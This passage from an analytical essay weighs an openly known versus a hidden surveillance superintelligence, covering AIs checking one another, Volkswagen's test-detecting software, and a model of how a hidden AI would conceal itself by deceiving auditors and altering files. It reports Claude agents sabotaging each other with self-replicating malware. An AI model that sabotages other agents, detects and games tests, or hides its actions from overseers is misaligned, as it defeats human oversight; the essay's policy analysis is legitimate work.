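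Suppose the guardian stops a biologist from buying a common enzyme and explains that her order completes a pattern found in 40 million other purchases. Reviewers can confirm that the purchases took place, but they may not be able to tell whether the pattern means what the guardian says it does, and more data would not help them. Diners in a restaurant can tell when somebody is staring, and the judge in Crespo's case could understand a tape, but people have little experience supervising an official whose reasons are too complicated to follow.

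People could still check many simpler things. The biologist could say that she never ordered the enzyme, or that her laboratory makes cheese. A journalist could count how many of the people the guardian stopped had recently campaigned against it. If the rules forbade cameras in bedrooms, a householder who found one could object without understanding advanced mathematics. A right to make such checks could have helped Peter Karlow, who lost his CIA career because his birth name began with K.

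Publishing the records would harm some of the people in them. The biologist's neighbours, for example, would learn that a superintelligence had suspected her. The guardian could withhold her name from the public and still prove that it had followed its rules, but she could contest the search only if she knew about it.

Detecting abuses also deters very little if no consequences follow, as with Syria's chemical weapons. Frazier's video mattered because Minnesota could put Chauvin on trial. If the guardian were stronger than every court and army, people could prove that it had broken its rules, but nobody could enforce them. A guardian might obey anyway because its builders had made it care about its rules, but then people would be relying on its good character more than on their ability to watch it.

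### AIs that watch each other

In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin asks whether humanity needs an AI "nanny" and argues for many different AIs that can hold one another accountable, which people cannot do for them. Companies, scientists and lawyers already catch each other's mistakes this way, and he thinks nothing else has ever restrained powerful people. An essay from the Foresight Institute traces the idea to an earlier book, *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and says humans would be most reassured by seeing a great diversity of "mega minds" keep each other honest.

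Brin developed the proposal in *AIlien Minds*, a book published in March 2026. An AI-written summary that Brin (2026) posted that month lists three parts. Each AI would have a distinct, lasting identity, so it could gain or lose a reputation. Incentives would reward AIs for policing one another, and formal contests, somewhat like trials, would let them challenge each other's claims. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he wants every AI agent to have a unique digital licence and wants "white hat" AIs to fight the dangerous ones.

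In May, in his updates to *AIlien Minds* (2026), he warned against relying on isolation instead. If people chain AIs up or cut them off from networks, he argued, the few that escape will be the ancestors of all that follow. A reader of the post asked whether AIs are individuals, since an AI need not run on a particular machine. This is a serious difficulty because a disgraced AI might copy itself and apply for another licence, while a disgraced company cannot easily start again with a new name and the same staff.

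Brin returned to the subject in August in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), where he discussed an experiment in which Anthropic gave three of its Claude agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling them about each other. Each agent assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another with self-replicating malware. Brin thinks this shows why AIs need to compete under clear incentives, which he calls the only conceivable route to "anything like a soft landing". The experiment shows what can happen without rules, but not that rules would turn the same rivalry into honest criticism. Brin himself notes that agents may cooperate when they find prey they can share, and humans might be that prey.

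The proposal also needs several AIs of roughly similar ability. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) give some reason to hope for this, arguing in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. If ten AIs each had an even chance of noticing a particular abuse, and their chances were independent, at least one would notice it 99.9 per cent of the time. But if one AI were so far ahead that each of the others had only a 1 per cent chance, at least one of ten would notice the abuse about 10 per cent of the time, and it would take about 300 to reach 95 per cent. These figures assume that the AIs do not share blind spots, but AIs trained on similar data probably would.

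A guardian superintelligence would be this sort of leader, and any AI able to check it properly would be capable enough to be a dangerous rival. The guardian would have to permit some near-equals and prevent others, which would mean choosing its own supervisors. Brin sees part of this problem when he writes that a diversity of AIs would be "an inconvenience, if you are already one of the monoliths".

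Brin hopes that a dominant AI would choose diversity anyway. It might notice that open societies have been more creative than hierarchies, and it might take the apparent absence of alien civilizations as a warning that hierarchies stagnate. But the AI could reject both arguments, and that absence has many other possible explanations. Brin does allow for a single "overmind" that supervises the other AIs, provided it interferes very little. Such an overmind would be close to an open guardian, with the other AIs as its critics.

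To decide whether the guardian was right about the biologist, a rival AI would have to examine her order and perhaps many of the 40 million purchases in the pattern. If ten AIs checked the decision, all ten might need access to the same private records. The biologist would have a much better chance of getting an unfair decision reversed, but eleven AIs, rather than one, would have seen her order.

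## Arguments that a hidden guardian could watch less

Rival AIs that check an open guardian's decisions would add to the surveillance. A defender of secrecy can also argue that an open guardian would have to watch more people even without such checks, because people who know about a guardian can evade or attack it.

### How Volkswagen passed a published test

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. They realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they cheated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains how. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. When Volkswagen's software recognized the sequence, it ran the emission controls properly. On the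 road, it reduced those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in America, and routine checks of cars already in use did not reveal the problem. Engineers at West Virginia University found the first clear sign of it, under a contract worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and up a mountain. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third mostly stayed within it, except in the mountains. The two worst cars, both Volkswagens according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from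 Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), had passed the standard laboratory test.

The software could not recognize the road tests, and testing two Volkswagens was enough to raise the alarm because the company had installed the software in every car of the same type.

Some polluters may respond to published timetables in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures the air at some sites only once every three, six or twelve days, and for years it published the dates on its website. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on days when monitors on the six-day schedule were off. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to reduce pollution on those days.

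The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on the off days of monitors that ran every third day. Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off, though their schedule has no gaps for a factory to exploit. One possible reason is that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air. The analysis did not show deliberate cheating at any particular site.

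An open guardian could need more checks than a hidden one because people who expect a check can try to evade it. Suppose a check would find a forbidden AI project 95 per cent of the time if the builders did not expect it, but only half the time if they did. An open guardian would then need five independent checks to do at least as well as a hidden guardian could with one.

### Secret tests of a public rule

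The road tests exposed Volkswagen because they showed its cars exceeding a public limit. The researchers could publish their results, and regulators could demand an explanation. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical faults while the regulators' questions became more specific. The company admitted the truth to regulators on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2015).

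The regulators then kept the rule public but made the tests secret. *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015) reports that an EPA official warned every carmaker to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet. His colleague Chris Grundler told reporters, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). Another official spoke of "the unpredictable EPA", according to Popular Science's *EPA Has ‘Long List’ Of Questions About New VW Software*.

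In November 2015 CARB reported that unfamiliar tests had again exposed the same behaviour, this time in an Audi and a larger Volkswagen. Later that month Volkswagen admitted that all its American diesels with 3-litre engines had contained cheating devices since 2009, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA Office of Inspector General likewise recommended restricting access to the monitoring timetable, without proposing changes to the pollution limits. This is close to von Stengel's advice to commit openly to a random schedule.

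An open guardian can therefore get much of the benefit of surprise by keeping only its methods secret, but not all of it, because people who know a rule have a reason to look for ways around any test. In 2014 Volkswagen updated its software to use the angle of the steering wheel as another way to recognize a laboratory test. Iraq hid a uranium enrichment programme from inspectors whose habits it knew well. Someone who has never heard of a limit on AI chips has no reason to hide their chips from a guardian.

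People who don't know about a hidden guardian may still want to hide their work from somebody else. A company building a superintelligence has competitors to hide from, and a man making a virus to kill millions of people already hides from the police. The guardian's secrecy therefore helps most with people who work openly because they believe they are doing nothing wrong. An open guardian could stop many of these people just by telling them that the work is forbidden.

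Public enforcement can be slow. Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026) reports that German fraud trials over Volkswagen's diesel cars were still going on in November 2026 and that the question of responsibility was unsettled. A hidden guardian could have switched the emission controls on permanently as soon as it found the cheating software. But Volkswagen's engineers would probably have noticed. In 2012 they had investigated hardware failures and suspected that test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. If the cars had been in that mode all the time, the engineers would have seen many more failures.

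### Attackers

People cannot plot against a guardian if they don't know it exists. An open guardian would have to expect attacks from governments that wanted to control it, companies whose projects it had stopped, and people who objected to living under a machine. It would need to look out for hackers, bombs outside its data centres and attempts to bribe its technicians. Many of these attackers would have no interest in building a rival, so they would not already be in *D*, the set of people whom the guardian watches for danger.

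This could be a large group. If one person in 10,000 seriously considered an attack, there would be 820,000 of them.

But most people who want to attack a superintelligence have no way to do it. The guardian could protect its machines instead of following everyone who hates it, much as a bank guards its vault without investigating everyone who is short of money. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, so that destroying one data centre would achieve little. It would already have to watch the few weapons that might defeat it, such as another superintelligence or a large nuclear arsenal.

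People could also damage a hidden guardian without knowing it exists. It needs computers and electricity, and would probably have to hide its machines among other people's. An accountant might close a data centre because she cannot explain its electricity bill. A technician might wipe the servers during an upgrade, or a security company might delete part of the guardian as a virus. An open guardian can tell such people which machines to leave alone, but a hidden one has to watch them.

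A more serious worry is that an open guardian might treat criticism as preparation for an attack. It would then watch many of the same journalists and campaigners as a hidden guardian, much as the CIA ended up watching student protesters when it looked for foreign agents among them. The guardian's rules would have to define what counts as an attack, and outsiders would have to be able to check that the guardian was following them.

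### Acting only a few times

A hidden guardian that almost never intervened might need to watch very few people for signs that they had discovered it. If it intervened five times in a century and 200 people saw something odd each time, there would be only 1,000 witnesses, most of whom would never meet.

However, the guardian does not control how many threats there are. As building AI takes less computing power, more groups will be able to try to build a superintelligence, and the guardian will have to stop them more often.

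The guardian also has to choose between acting early and acting late. Early interventions are easier to disguise because investors often pull out of new companies. But it is hard to tell at that stage which companies would have succeeded, so the guardian has to stop many that would have failed anyway. If it waits until only the dangerous project is left, it has to wreck a nearly finished project that has cost billions of dollars, and the owners will pay for a thorough investigation.

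Suppose 100 projects start and only one would succeed. If stopping a project early carries a 0.1 per cent risk of exposure, a guardian that stops all 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden. If it waits and stops only the one that would succeed, at a 10 per cent risk of exposure, its chance is also 90 per cent. With these invented numbers, acting a hundred times less often does not make the guardian any safer from discovery.

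A hidden guardian would need to act least often if it could tell early which of 100 projects was the dangerous one. It could then make a single small intervention, such as getting the founder a better job offer elsewhere. But it would have to understand all 100 projects well enough to identify the right one, which could mean reading the private notes of everyone involved.

### Seeing everything already

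A superintelligence might have access to every phone, camera and computer in the world. If so, it would already see any engineer or auditor who might discover it while it was looking for dangerous people, and keeping its existence secret would not require it to watch anyone else.

That would mean both guardians watch equally broadly, not that the hidden one watches less. The argument also equates having access to a record with reading it. Even if an open guardian could read everything, it could leave the auditor's messages unopened under a public rule, whereas a hidden guardian has to open them whenever she might be getting close to its secret.

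An open guardian could also give up some of its access and rely on cryptographic proofs instead.

Another version of the argument relies on intelligence instead of access. A very good detective can work out a lot from a few facts, and a superintelligence might need little more than public records to identify everyone who was dangerous or about to discover it. It would then hardly need to look into anyone's private life.

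If better reasoning let a hidden guardian watch fewer people, it would let an open one do the same. If each could rule out nine tenths of the people it would otherwise have to watch, the ratio between the numbers they watched would stay the same. Either guardian would also have to check some of the people it had ruled out to learn how often it was wrong. If it could reliably guess what was in someone's diary, she might feel that it had invaded her privacy almost as badly as if it had read the diary.

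### A model of three dangers

A simple model illustrates how much the comparison depends on the kind of danger, but most of its numbers are invented.

An open guardian watches |*D*| people, where the bars mean the number of people in a set. A hidden guardian, which must also watch the set *S* of people who could detect it, watches

|*D*| + |*S*| − |*D* ∩ *S*|,

where the last term is the number of people in both sets, whom it would otherwise count twice.

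UNESCO's 2021 science report counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. Suppose one in ten of them, or 890,000, works in a field where evidence of the guardian might turn up. Adding 110,000 auditors, journalists, intelligence officers and others makes *S* one million people.

For a danger that anybody can create, such as Bostrom's easy nukes, *D* is everyone in the world. For an AI that needs many chips, *D* could be the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and his colleagues counted at the top AI companies in 2025. For a danger that needs only expert research, such as an engineered virus, suppose that 450,000 people have the necessary skills and that 400,000 of them could detect the guardian.

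| Danger | Could cause it (*D*) | Could detect the guardian (*S*) | In both sets | Open guardian watches | Hidden guardian watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody can create it | 8.2 billion | 1 million | 1 million | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Needs many chips | 5,000 | 1 million | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| Needs only expert research | 450,000 | 1 million | 400,000 | 450,000 | 1.05 million |

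When anybody can create the danger, a hidden guardian would watch as many people as an open one. When the danger is an AI that needs many chips, the hidden guardian watches 200 times as many, because few people can build such an AI but the guardian must also watch the many who could notice that something keeps stopping it. When the danger needs only expert research, the hidden guardian watches about 2.3 times as many. The difference is smaller because a virologist who could make a dangerous virus is also well placed to notice tampering with virology experiments. As AI comes to need less computing power, more people would gradually become able to build it, so the open guardian's largest advantage might not last.

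The table leaves out evasion and attacks, which could add people to the open guardian's list. In the second row, cancelling the open guardian's advantage would take 995,000 extra people, or about one person in 8,200. That is about 120 times Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, if the residual is one person in a million. A machine that forbids a valuable technology could plausibly make that many enemies, but most of them could not get near its computers, so it probably wouldn't have to watch them all individually.

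The result depends just as much on the size of *S*. If the hidden guardian had only 1,000 witnesses, an open guardian with 1,000 extra attackers to watch would have no advantage. A defender of secrecy must therefore show that a hidden guardian could keep *S* very small, and the amount of research in the world makes that difficult. Worldwide spending on research and development was $3.48 trillion in 2024, according to NCSES's *Discovery*, a chapter of an American government report on science. Scientists and engineers published 3.5 million articles that year, according to the same report, as quoted by AAU, an association of research universities.

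Suppose each article independently has a one in a million chance of exposing the guardian. The guardian would then have only about a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. For a 90 per cent chance, the average risk would have to be about one in 33 million per article. The risk might already be that low, since most articles are about things the guardian has never touched. Reading published articles also invades nobody's privacy. But the guardian could not stop an article already in print, so it would have to read drafts, laboratory notebooks and letters between colleagues.

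### When concealment requires more concealment

So far *S* has had a fixed size, but hiding something from one person can give someone else something to discover. Suppose the guardian deletes a file to mislead an auditor. Her assistant remembers the file, so the guardian has to watch him too. If it then alters his copy of the file, the technician who maintains the backups may notice.

Let *N* be the number of people whom the guardian has to watch for discovery at the start. Suppose it has to conceal something from each of them, and each act of concealment requires it to watch *r* further people, who each require another such act. The total is

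*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + *r*³*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the watching spreads until the guardian runs out of people. Epidemics behave in much the same way, dying out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

The table uses the 995,000 people whom the hidden guardian watched only for discovery in the example with many chips.

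| *r* | People watched for discovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 995,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 million |
| 0.9 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 100 million |
| 1 or more | No limit except the size of the population |

If *r* were 2, the guardian would be watching everyone on Earth after about 13 more rounds. The CIA's mole hunt grew in a somewhat similar way, though more because of suspicion than concealment.

The formula exaggerates in two ways. It counts every new witness as someone the guardian was not already watching, which becomes less likely as the list gets longer. It also assumes that the guardian has to deceive everybody it watches, when it could read most people's messages and do nothing. A more realistic estimate is

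*r* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is the share of watched people whom the guardian has to deceive and *w* is the average number of new people who might notice each deception. If it deceives one person in 100 and each deception has 20 new witnesses, *r* is 0.2 and the total is only 1.25 times *N*. If it has to deceive one person in 20, *r* is 1.

A skilful guardian would try to keep both numbers down. It could choose interventions that already have an ordinary explanation, and avoid people who keep careful records or talk to many colleagues. It could also steer people with true information instead of lies, as Kurchatov did with his stolen results. A superintelligence might be good enough at this to keep *r* well below 1 for a long time.

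Other people could raise *r* again by adding witnesses to each deception. Laboratories do this when they share their raw data, as do bystanders who film accidents and insurers who compare claims. Ordinary AI assistants that check their owners' records for anything odd would also add witnesses. If they raised the number of new witnesses from 20 to 100, a guardian that still deceived only one person in 100 would have an *r* of 1.
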